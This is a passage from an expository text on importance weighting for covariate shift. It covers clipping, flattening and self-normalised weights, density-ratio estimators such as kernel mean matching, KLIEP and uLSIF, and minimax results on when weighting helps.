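A more serious limitation is that $M$ is often infinite. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost indistinguishable, but the ratio of their densities grows without limit as $x$ increases. The huge weights belong to inputs that hardly ever occur under either distribution, and the mean squared weight is just 1.0025. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a second bound that requires only a finite $d_2$. Its margin shrinks roughly as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of 4 times.

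They also show that a large $d_2$ can cause large errors in the weighted estimate itself, so the problem is not a by-product of their proof. If the weights are bounded and the family of functions includes one that is always wrong, then under mild conditions there is a fixed chance that the weighted estimate for some function misses its target risk by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/4n}$.

### Taming the weights

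Most remedies accept some bias to reduce variance. Truncation, also called clipping, replaces every weight above a threshold $\theta$ with $\theta$. In the age example, a cap of 2 halves the weight of old patients, and the estimated error falls from 17% to $(40 \times 0.25 + 40 \times 2)/1000 = 9\%$. This estimate is almost as wrong as the unweighted one because old patients, whose weights were capped, make up most of the target population.

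In their experiment, Cortes and colleagues similarly found that capping the weights made no difference until it reached the largest 1%, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights are genuine than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. They had more success replacing each weight with the average for its quantile, which made the classifier learn faster than it did with the original weights.

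Theoretical results are more favorable to truncation. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that for kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of regression, a well-chosen threshold can make the fit converge faster than the exact weights do. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (2022) cites a proof that truncated weights are close to the best possible for this method when the mean squared weight is finite. These results don't contradict the failed experiment, because they depend on a threshold that suits the problem. A threshold that suits 1,000 examples is generally too low for a million, where the variance is smaller and the bias matters more.

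Flattening is gentler because it shrinks large weights without making them all equal. With an exponent of 0.5, the weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.5 and 2. Flattening can also make an infinite variance finite. For a normal source with variance 1 and a normal target with the same mean but variance 4, the mean squared weight is finite for any exponent below 2/3.

A third option is the relative weight

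$$\frac{q(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\,q(x)},$$

which compares the target with a mixture of source and target. It can never exceed $1/\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1 limits every weight to 10. Sugiyama (2021), in *Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, prefers it to flattening when the ratio is unknown. His argument is that an unreliable estimate of the ratio is still unreliable after flattening, whereas a learner can estimate the relative weight directly without ever computing the ratio.

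Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Suppose the sample happens to contain 220 old patients instead of 200. The weights then add up to $780 \times 0.25 + 220 \times 4 = 1075$, so dividing by $n = 1000$ would give a model that is wrong about everyone an estimated error of 107.5%. Dividing by 1,075 gives the correct 100%. For the model with 17% target error, self-normalisation makes the estimate from the 1,000 source patients about as precise as one from 270 target patients, up from about 230. It also reduces the effect of the cap, since the estimate with a cap of 2 becomes $90/600$, or 15%. However, it introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

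Self-normalisation doesn't change which function has the lowest score in training. Rosenberg notes that this is because the sum of the weights, which the score is divided by, doesn't depend on $f$. The division does matter if the learner adds a penalty of fixed size for complex functions, because it changes how much the losses count against the penalty. Self-normalisation also doesn't fix an estimate that depends on a few examples. If one weight is larger than all the others together, that example still has more than half of the total weight after the division.

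### Choosing how strongly to weight

Flattening the weights requires choosing the exponent. The standard method for such choices is cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Under covariate shift, this measures error on the source rather than the target, because the held-out examples come from the source. In the straight-line example, it would favour the flat line $y = 1$, which is the best line for the source.

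Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct cross-validation for the shift by multiplying each held-out loss by its weight. The model was not trained on the held-out example, so it can be treated as a fixed function and the weighting identity applies. When one example is held out at a time, the average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples. This result does not depend on the loss or the training method, so it covers classification, where earlier model-selection methods for covariate shift did not apply.

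They tested the method by fitting a straight line to the function $\sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$ from 150 noisy examples. The source inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing the exponent by ordinary cross-validation gave an average target error of 0.356. Weighted cross-validation gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 from picking the exponent with the lowest target error each time. The method worked well even though the 150 examples, with full weights, have an effective sample size of only about 10. It helped that there were only 11 exponents to choose from and that they led to very different errors.

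The method uses the full weights to choose how much to flatten them, so its scores are least reliable when the weights vary most, which is also when flattening matters most. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which importance-weighted estimates were consistently below the true error. An unbiased estimator can behave this way when a few rare examples have enormous weights. Most samples contain none of these examples and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional sample gives one that is far too high.

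*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (August 2026) proposes fitting a linear model for each exponent on a grid, such as 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and averaging the models instead of choosing a single exponent. The method learns the proportions of the average from the data by minimising a score with two parts. The first is the squared difference, over the target inputs, between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted model, which has little bias but may have a lot of variance. Minimising this part alone would always give the fully weighted model, since the difference would then be zero. The second part is a penalty that grows with the noise in the labels and with how closely the average's random errors track those of the fully weighted model.

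The accompanying theorems match Shimodaira's two cases. If the model is misspecified, the method's excess target error approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates as the sample grows. If the model is well-specified and the penalty increases slowly with the sample size, nearly all of the weight in the average goes to models with exponents close to 0. Both results assume that the learner can estimate the density ratio accurately and that the ratio is bounded, which rules out even Shalizi's two nearly identical normal distributions.

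The same paper tests the method on US birth records, using data from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. With 50 to 200 labelled births, averaging had the lowest error of the ten methods at every sample size, but the margins were small. Its mean squared error was less than 0.001 squared kilograms below that of weighted cross-validation, while birth weights have a variance of roughly 0.25 squared kilograms. At all four sample sizes, full weighting did worse than no weighting, and capping the largest 10% of the weights hardly improved it.

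## How is the density ratio estimated from samples?

Importance weighting requires the ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ at every training example. Users rarely know this ratio unless they designed the selection themselves, so they normally have to estimate it from the source inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the target inputs $u_1,\dots,u_m$, without labels.

### Why not estimate the two densities?

The most direct approach is to estimate $p$ and $q$ separately and divide, usually with kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on each data point and averages the curves. This works with one or two inputs, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, point out that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, if we divide the range of each input into ten intervals, one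 input gives ten cells to fill with data and ten inputs give ten billion.

Dividing one estimated density by the other magnifies the estimation errors. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, note that a small error in the source density can lead to a very large weight. If the source density is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the weight doubles, whereas the same error at a density of 0.5 changes the weight by only 1%. Inputs with the largest true weights are mostly rare in the source, so this problem is worst for the weights that matter most.

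The ratio can also be much simpler than either density. If two hospitals have the same mix of patients, the ratio is 1 everywhere, even if the joint distribution of age, weight and blood pressure is complicated. Direct methods therefore fit the ratio without estimating $p$ or $q$.

### Kernel mean matching

If the weights are right, the weighted source sample should have about the same averages as the target sample. In the earlier example, 20% of source patients and 80% of target patients are old. Requiring the weighted share of each age group to match the target gives a weight of 4 for old patients and 0.25 for the others, without estimating either density.

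With continuous inputs, matching the mean of each input isn't enough, since two distributions can have the same means and still differ. Huang and colleagues' method, kernel mean matching, compares the averages of a very long (often infinite) list of features $\Phi(x)$ instead. It picks weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \Phi(u_j) \Big\rVert^2$$

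subject to $0 \le w_i \le B$ and an average weight within $\varepsilon$ of 1. Nobody has to compute the features, because the objective depends only on their inner products, and a kernel function $k(x,x')$ gives these directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as similar. Multiplying out the square and dropping constants leaves

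$$\frac12\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,k(x_i,x_j) - \sum_i w_i\kappa_i, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j} k(x_i,u_j).$$

A source example with many target inputs nearby has a large $\kappa_i$ and tends to get a large weight. The first term spreads the weight among source examples that are close together. The optimization problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably.

With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the true ratio is the only solution. For finite samples, Huang and colleagues prove that the true weights leave a mismatch of at most order $\sqrt{B^2/n + 1/m}$. This bound doesn't depend on the number of input variables, but $n$ source examples count for only $n/B^2$ target examples, so matching needs more source examples when the ratio is large. They warn that the result bounds only the mismatch between the averages and doesn't guarantee that the estimated weights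 are close to the true ones.

One evaluation of kernel mean matching used 699 breast cancer cases with nine features. In one set of runs, a case entered the training set with probability 0.8 if a particular feature was above 5 and 0.2 otherwise. Kernel mean matching consistently beat unweighted training, and it matched or beat weighting by the true selection probabilities. Across 23 experiments on a wider set of benchmarks, it always beat unweighted training and was the most accurate of the three methods in 13.

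A plausible reason that estimated weights can work better than the true ones is that they correct for chance variation in the sample as well as for the shift. The earlier sample happened to contain 220 old patients instead of 200, so the true weight of 4 gives them too much influence. Matching the averages lowers their weight to $0.8/0.22 \approx 3.64$.

The main weakness of kernel mean matching is that the user has to choose $\sigma$, $B$ and $\varepsilon$ without a good way to check them. The method returns weights for the training examples but no function that gives the weight of a new input, so the user can't test the weight estimates on held-out data. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) explains that choosing the settings that lead to the best predictor doesn't work either, because ordinary cross-validation is biased under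 covariate shift and importance-weighted cross-validation requires the weights that the user is trying to estimate.

### KLIEP

Their own method, the Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), fits a function and so avoids this problem. It models the ratio as a weighted sum of simple non-negative functions,

$$\hat w(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^b \alpha_\ell\,\varphi_\ell(x), \qquad \alpha_\ell \ge 0.$$

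The functions $\varphi_\ell$ are usually Gaussian kernels centred on up to 100 of the target inputs, because the ratio tends to be large where target inputs are common, and it needs the most detail where it is large.

If $\hat w$ is right, then $\hat w(x)\,p(x)$ is the target density. KLIEP minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the true target density and this product:

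$$\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{\hat w(x)\,p(x)}\,dx = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \hat w(x)].$$

Only the last term depends on the model, and it is an average over the target. The method therefore maximises $\frac1m\sum_j \log \hat w(u_j)$, subject to $\frac1n\sum_i \hat w(x_i) = 1$. The constraint stops $\hat w$ from growing without limit. For the two age groups, KLIEP maximises $0.2\log a + 0.8\log b$ subject to $0.8a + 0.2b = 1$, which again gives $a = 0.25$ and $b = 4$.

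To choose the kernel width, a user fits the model on some of the target inputs and computes the average of $\log\hat w$ on the rest. This needs no labelled data, and target inputs are often plentiful. In the accompanying theory, the error shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ with a fixed set of functions, and slightly more slowly with a flexible set. The proof assumes that the ratio lies between two positive constants.

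KLIEP goes through all the target inputs at each optimisation step, which is slow when there are millions. *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues, 2007) replaces the sum with a model in which $\log\hat w$ is linear in the functions $\varphi_\ell$. The target sample then enters the objective only through the average of each function, so one pass through it is enough.

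### A classifier that separates source from target

Another approach turns the problem into ordinary classification. The user pools the two samples, labels each input by the sample it came from, and trains a classifier to estimate $c(x)$, the probability that an input $x$ from the pool belongs to the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds $c(x)/(1-c(x))$ equal $m\,q(x)/(n\,p(x))$, so

$$w(x) = \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

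Suppose there are 1,000 source patients, 200 of them old, and 500 target patients, 400 of them old. When the two samples are pooled, an old patient comes from the target with probability $400/600$, which is odds of 2. Multiplying by the ratio of source to target sample sizes, $1000/500$, gives a weight of 4. For young patients the odds are $100/800$ and the weight is 0.25.

This method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and ordinary cross-validation can tune the classifier because we know which sample each input came from. But the probabilities have to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than classifying most inputs correctly. If one classifier gives an input a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.999, they make the same decision about it, but with samples of equal size the resulting weights are 99 and 999.

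### Least-squares importance fitting

Kanamori and colleagues fit the ratio by least squares, as if it were an ordinary regression problem. This looks impossible at first, because nobody has observed the true ratio at any input. Their starting point is the squared error between model and ratio, averaged over the source:

$$\begin{aligned}
J_0 &= \frac12\int \big(\hat w(x) - w(x)\big)^2 p(x)\,dx \\
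&= \frac12\int \hat w(x)^2 p(x)\,dx - \int \hat w(x)\,w(x)\,p(x)\,dx + \frac12\int w(x)^2 p(x)\,dx.
\end{aligned}$$

In the middle term, $w(x)\,p(x)$ is just $q(x)$, so the unknown ratio disappears. The last term contains the ratio but not the model, so it is a constant that doesn't affect which model is best. What remains is

$$J = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w(x)^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat w(x)].$$

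Both terms are averages that the two samples can estimate. With the same kind of model as in KLIEP, the sample version is $\frac12\alpha^\top H\alpha - h^\top\alpha$, where

$$H_{\ell\ell'} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\ell(x_i)\,\varphi_{\ell'}(x_i), \qquad h_\ell = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \varphi_\ell(u_j).$$

The matrix $H$ comes entirely from the source and the vector $h$ entirely from the target.

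The constrained version, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), requires every $\alpha_\ell \ge 0$ and adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell$ to limit overfitting. The solution is piecewise linear in $\lambda$, so an algorithm can compute it for every $\lambda$ in one run. But rounding errors build up during the run, and Kanamori and colleagues found the results unreliable when $\lambda$ was small.

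The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative and uses the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(H + \lambda I)\alpha = h$, so the solution is

$$\hat\alpha = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}h,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A final step replaces any negative coefficient with zero. With 100 kernels, this means solving 100 linear equations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

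For the two age groups, let $\varphi_1$ be 1 for young patients and 0 for old ones, and let $\varphi_2$ be the reverse. Then $H = \mathrm{diag}(0.8, 0.2)$, since 80% of source patients are young, and $h = (0.2, 0.8)$. With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and $0.8/0.2 = 4$, which equal the true density ratios. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$ and $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$. The weight for old patients shrinks by a third and the weight for young patients by only a ninth, because the source has fewer old patients, so adding 0.1 to their denominator makes a larger relative difference.

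Much of this shrinkage is harmless. The new weights average 0.71 under the source instead of 1, and dividing by that average gives 0.31 and 3.75. For the model in the earlier example, whose true target error is 17%, the shrunken weights give an estimate of 11.6% without this correction and 16.3% with it. (LSIF with the same $\lambda$ gives 0.125 and 3.5, and from $\lambda = 0.2$ it sets the weight of young patients to exactly zero.)

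The minimum of $J$ also provides an estimate of the effective sample size, which depends on the mean squared weight. At the true ratio, $J_0$ is zero, so $J$ equals minus half the mean squared weight. In the example, $J$ is $-1.625$ at the minimum, so the mean squared weight is 3.25.

To choose $\lambda$ and the kernel width, uLSIF uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one source input and one target input, refits, and computes $J$ on the removed pair. Doing this for every pair would normally take $n$ refits. But removing one source input with feature vector $\varphi_i$ changes $H$ in a very simple way, and a standard matrix identity gives the new inverse from a single old one. With $A = H + \frac{n-1}{n}\lambda I$, the inverse needed for the $i$th refit is

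$$\frac{n-1}{n}\left(A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1}\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top A^{-1}}{n - \varphi_i^\top A^{-1}\varphi_i}\right).$$

The score is exact, and computing it takes about as long as fitting the model once.

### How well do these methods work?

Kanamori and colleagues compared five methods on normal distributions with 1 to 20 inputs, using 100 source points and 1,000 target points, and repeated each test 100 times. The two distributions differed only in the mean of the first input, which was 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The mean squared weight is therefore about 2.7 for any number of inputs, and adding inputs tests how well each method handles irrelevant ones. The error of the kernel density method rose sharply with the number of inputs, while the classifier, KLIEP and uLSIF had much smaller errors. Kernel mean matching did poorly, which Kanamori and colleagues attribute to a bad kernel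 width. Including the time to choose settings, uLSIF was about five times faster than the classifier.

They then used the estimated weights to train predictors on nine benchmark datasets with 7 to 21 input variables. In each run they picked one variable at random, made low values of it rarer in the target, and trained on 100 labelled examples with 500 target inputs. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, with 100 runs on each.

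| Method | Choice of settings | Error relative to no weighting | Computing time relative to uLSIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kernel density estimates | Cross-validation | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| Kernel mean matching | Median distance between inputs | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| Logistic classifier | Cross-validation | 1.07 | 3.27 |
| KLIEP | Cross-validation on target inputs | 0.94 | 2.23 |
| uLSIF | Leave-one-out | 0.96 | 1.00 |

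Three of the five methods did worse than no weighting on average, and the best reduced the error by only 6%. uLSIF did slightly worse than no weighting on three of the nine datasets. Masashi Sugiyama co-authored the papers that introduced KLIEP and uLSIF, so a comparison by someone else would be useful. Still, the results suggest that with only 100 labelled examples, estimating the weights can easily add more error than the correction removes.

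A more accurate ratio estimate also doesn't always lead to a better predictor. On one dataset with 20 inputs, the density method cut the error by 13%, more than KLIEP or uLSIF did, even though it is the least suited of the three to so many inputs.

The poor result for kernel mean matching conflicts with Huang and colleagues' experiments, where it always helped. The kernel width probably explains much of the difference. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues ran the method on the same nine datasets with several widths in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*. Its average error relative to no weighting was 1.00 at a width of 0.01, 0.98 at 0.3 and 1.20 at 1. So the method can help a little with a good width, but a user without target labels has no reliable way to find one.

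### The relative density ratio

All of these methods have trouble when the ratio has no upper limit. If the mean squared weight is infinite, the constant that least squares drops is infinite too, and any model with a maximum value has an infinite squared error. In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) therefore estimate the relative ratio from the previous section, $w_\alpha(x) = q(x)/(\alpha\,q(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x))$, which never exceeds $1/\alpha$. The only change to uLSIF is that $H$ is computed from both samples, with weight $\alpha$ on the target sample and $1-\alpha$ on the source sample. The solution is still $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}h$.

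However, this biases the estimate of the target error. In the age example, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives weights of 0.4 and 1.6. After normalisation, the estimated error is 12.5%, halfway between the source error of 8% and the target error of 17%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights are 0.27 and 3.08, and the estimate is 16.1%.

Yamada and colleagues measured the benefit on outlier detection, which uses the ratio without training a predictor. They mixed 5% outliers into normally distributed data and used 100 examples in each sample. With one input, the ordinary ratio did best, with an area under the curve of 0.933, against 0.896 for $\alpha = 0.95$. With ten inputs, $\alpha = 0.95$ scored higher, at 0.859 against 0.842. A smoother function is less informative but easier to estimate when there are many inputs and little data.

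### One family of methods

These objectives look quite different, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, show that existing direct methods are special cases of one scheme. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function $f$ and measures the gap between $f$ at the true value and the tangent line drawn at the estimate. Averaged over the source, the gap between ratio and model is

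$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[f(w) - f(\hat w) - f'(\hat w)(w - \hat w)\big].$$

The same two steps as in least squares make this usable. The term $f(w)$ doesn't depend on the model, and $\mathbb{E}_p[w f'(\hat w)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_q[f'(\hat w)]$, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[f'(\hat w)\,\hat w - f(\hat w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[f'(\hat w)\big].$$

Different choices of $f$ give the familiar methods:

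- $f(t) = t^2/2$ gives $\frac12\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat w]$, which is least-squares importance fitting.
- $f(t) = t\log t - t$ gives $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log\hat w]$, which is KLIEP with a term in place of the constraint.
- $f(t) = t\log t - (1+t)\log(1+t)$ gives the loss of a logistic classifier trained on samples of equal size.

The choice of objective determines which errors matter most. Suppose the estimate is off by 10% at two points, one with a true weight of 1 and the other with a true weight of 100. Least squares penalizes the second error 10,000 times as much as the first, KLIEP's objective 100 times as much, and the classifier's objective only about twice as much. Least squares therefore concentrates on the largest weights, which dominate the weighted loss but are also the hardest to estimate.

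### Flexible networks and distant distributions

The original methods used at most a few hundred kernels and a penalty. A neural network is flexible enough to lower the objective without estimating the ratio, because the objective is only an average over samples. Take the least-squares objective, $\frac1{2n}\sum_i\hat w(x_i)^2 - \frac1m\sum_j\hat w(u_j)$. A network that outputs 0 at every source input and 1,000 at every target input scores $-1{,}000$, and raising the second number lowers the score without limit. This network gives every training example a weight of zero.

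Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this "train-loss hacking" and correct for it. If no true weight exceeds $M$, then $p(x) \ge q(x)/M$ everywhere, so $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w^2]$ must be at least $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat w^2]/M$. A network that has memorised the samples violates this inequality. For least squares, the corrected objective is

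$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac12\hat{\mathbb{E}}_p[\hat w^2] - \tfrac1{2M}\hat{\mathbb{E}}_q[\hat w^2]\Big) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}_q\Big[\tfrac{1}{2M}\hat w^2 - \hat w\Big],$$

where the hats mark sample averages. This is the old objective rearranged, except that the first part can't go below zero. The second part is lowest when $\hat w = M$, so the total can't fall below $-M/2$. The correction improved outlier detection in their experiments, but the user has to supply $M$, which is usually unknown.

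A classifier can fail in a similar way if it separates the two samples perfectly, because its estimated probabilities then move towards 0 and 1 for as long as training continues. Every source example gets a weight close to zero, and the relative sizes of the weights depend largely on when training stopped.

Held-out data can show whether this is overfitting. If the classifier labels only about half of new examples correctly, with samples of equal size, it has memorised its training data, and a simpler model or a stronger penalty may help. If it is also nearly perfect on new examples, the two distributions are far apart. Suppose there are 100 independent features with variance 1, and the mean of each differs by 0.5 between source and target. No single feature separates the two well, but the best possible classifier is right 99.4% of the time. The typical source example has a true weight of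 about 0.000004, although the average is 1. No estimator could learn such a ratio from a few thousand examples, and even the exact weights would be almost useless.

A network can separate two samples almost perfectly using features that are irrelevant to the prediction. For example, it could tell two hospitals' scans apart by a mark that one scanner leaves in the corner of each image. The ratio would then be extreme, even if patients at the two hospitals were very similar.

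### Estimating the weights and the predictor together

In the standard two-step approach, errors in the weights carry over into the predictor, and the first step takes no account of which errors matter for the second. Lu and colleagues review two alternatives. The joint approach chooses weights and predictor at the same time by minimising an upper bound on the target risk. A simple bound of this kind holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and any candidate weight function $g$:

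$$\tfrac12 R_q(f)^2 \le \big(\mathbb{E}_p[g(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_p\big[(g(x) - w(x))^2\big].$$

The first term is the squared weighted loss. The second is the least-squares error of the weights, which a learner can minimise without knowing $w$, as in LSIF. The learner can therefore use slightly wrong weights if they reduce the weighted loss by enough. But the bound is fairly loose. Even with exact weights, it only guarantees that the error in the age example is below 24%, while the actual error is 17%.

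The dynamic approach alternates between estimating the importance weights and training the predictor. It suits deep networks because the two tasks depend on each other. Good features make the density ratio easier to estimate, but learning those features requires the importance weights.

### Ratios without an upper limit

Most theory on estimated weights assumes that the ratio is bounded, which fails even in simple cases. If source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target density is $-\log x$, the ratio grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, handle such cases in three steps. They estimate the relative ratio, cap the estimate slightly below its maximum of $1/\alpha$, and convert the result back to an ordinary ratio with

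$$w(x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w_\alpha(x)}{1 - \alpha\,w_\alpha(x)}.$$

The cap is essential because the conversion magnifies errors in large weights. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a true weight of 100 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.98. An estimate of 1.99 is off by only 0.5% but converts to a weight of 199.

Liu and colleagues prove that regression with these weights can learn at close to the best possible rate. The proof requires the cap to rise with the sample size, the relative ratio to be smooth, and the number of unlabelled inputs to grow as a power of the number of labelled examples. The average of the ratio raised to some power above 2 must also be finite, which excludes targets so spread out that the mean squared weight is infinite.

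### Weighting in a learned representation

Another way to make the ratio easier to estimate is to ignore changes that are unrelated to the label. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first train a network on the source labels to compress each input into a short list of features. They then use a classifier to estimate the ratio between the source and target distributions of those features, and train a weighted predictor on the features.

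If the features keep everything in the input that helps predict the label, these weights still give the correct target risk. Each new weight is the average of the original weights over all source inputs with the same features, so the mean squared weight cannot increase. In the earlier example with 20 shifted inputs, 1,000 source examples had an effective sample size of about 7. If the label depends on only one of those inputs, weighting by that input alone raises the effective sample size to about 779.

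The compression also makes the ratio easier to estimate. For a function with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), Jiao and colleagues improve their bound on the excess error from about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+k)}$ with $k$ inputs to about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ with $d$ features. With $\beta = 2$, 100 inputs and 5 features, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with the features, compared with $2^{52}$ times as much with the inputs. On six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants they compared.

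These gains depend on the features keeping the relevant information, and the network learns those features from source labels only. If it discards an input that matters, the problem may no longer be a covariate shift, as in the two-hospital example when the model lacked the patients' age. Jiao and colleagues' general bound includes a term for this kind of error, but a user without target labels can't measure it.

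## When is weighting needed, and what is the best any method can do?

Estimating weights adds error, so it matters whether a learner needs them. An upper bound on one method's error can't answer that question, because another method might do better. Theorists therefore look for the minimax rate.

The minimax error for a class of problems, such as all linear relations with a given pair of input distributions, is the lowest worst-case error that any method achieves over that class. The minimax rate is how fast this error falls as the sample grows. Ten times as much data cuts the error to a tenth at a rate of $1/n$, but only to about a third at $n^{-1/2}$. Proving a rate requires an upper bound, which shows that some method reaches it, and a lower bound, which shows that no method beats it. The lower bound usually comes from finding several relations in the class that differ on the target but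 produce nearly identical source data. Minimax rates ignore constant factors, and they describe the hardest problems in a class, which may be much harder than the typical one.

### When the model contains the truth

For well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters, Shimodaira had shown that equal weights are the best weights in large samples. This left open whether some entirely different method could do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that none can, up to a constant factor. Unweighted maximum likelihood, using source data alone, has an excess target error of order

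$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T\, I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

and no method has a better worst case over the possible parameter values. The lower bound holds for each pair of input distributions separately, so even a learner who knew both distributions exactly could not beat it.

Here $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the source and the target, which measure how sharply the data distinguish between nearby parameter values. The inverse $I_S^{-1}$ gives the variance of the estimated parameters, and $I_T$ gives how much errors in those parameters raise the loss on the target. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up these increases.

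In linear regression with noise of variance 1, the information matrix is the average of $xx^\top$. Suppose two independent inputs with mean zero have variances 1 and 0.01 in the source, and both have variance 1 in the target. Then $I_T I_S^{-1}$ has diagonal entries 1 and 100, so the trace is 101, compared with 2 without a shift. The second input's slope is hard to estimate because that input hardly varies in the source, and any error in the slope is multiplied by much larger input values in the target. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about 50 times as much data. If the source and target are swapped, the trace is only 1.01.

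Weighting would make the harder case worse. If the inputs are normally distributed, the mean squared weight is infinite, because the second input's variance is 100 times larger in the target. Ge and colleagues' result for the unweighted fit holds without any limit on the density ratio.

The difference is also large in the earlier example, where each of the 20 inputs was shifted by 0.5 and weighting reduced 1,000 examples to an effective sample size of about 7. For a linear model without an intercept, the trace is 25 with the shift and 20 without it. Without weighting, the 1,000 examples are therefore about as useful as 800 target examples.

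A shift can increase the error even when it is irrelevant to the label. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the target inputs move a distance $r$ in a direction that doesn't affect the label, and the error grows as $(d + r^2)/n$ with $d$ inputs. Maximum likelihood doesn't assume that the direction is irrelevant, so it estimates a small false effect, which the shift magnifies. An analyst who knew which inputs to ignore could avoid this.

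Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large modern models are flexible enough to represent almost any true relationship. This is the weakest part of their case for going without weights, because their theorem applies only above a minimum sample size that grows with the number of parameters. For logistic regression, this minimum is proportional to $d^4(1+r^6)$, which is 160,000 for 20 inputs even without a shift, although they say it may be higher than necessary. The theorem does not cover models with more parameters than examples.

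### When the model is wrong

If the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong function, as it did when fitting a line to $x^2$. The weighted version converges to the best function in the family, and Ge and colleagues bound its excess error by a multiple of $\mathrm{Tr}(G_w H_w^{-1})/n$. Here $H_w$ is the average curvature of the loss on the target, and $G_w$ is the source average of $w(x)^2\,\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$, where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss. Each example's contribution to $G_w$ therefore grows with the square of its weight. The result requires the density ratio to have an upper limit.

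They also prove that weighting is minimax optimal in some misspecified problems, but this lower bound is much weaker than the one for well-specified models, because it holds for one specially constructed combination of distributions, possible truths and model family. It does not establish how often weighting is the best possible method.

The sample size at which weighting starts to help depends on how wrong the model is. Suppose the inputs follow the earlier normal distributions, with means 0 and 1 and variance 1, and the label is $x + cx^2$ plus noise of variance 1. For small $c$, a straight line fitted without weights has a target error about $5c^2 + 3/n$ above that of the best line. With weights, the excess is about $8.2/n$. Weighting therefore gives the lower error only when $n$ is above roughly $1/c^2$, which is on the order of 100 examples for $c = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $c = 0.01$.

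### Kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression fits a much more flexible family. It minimises the average squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$, where the norm $\lVert f\rVert$ is larger for rougher functions. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) assume that the true function has a finite norm and study the case where no density ratio exceeds $B$.

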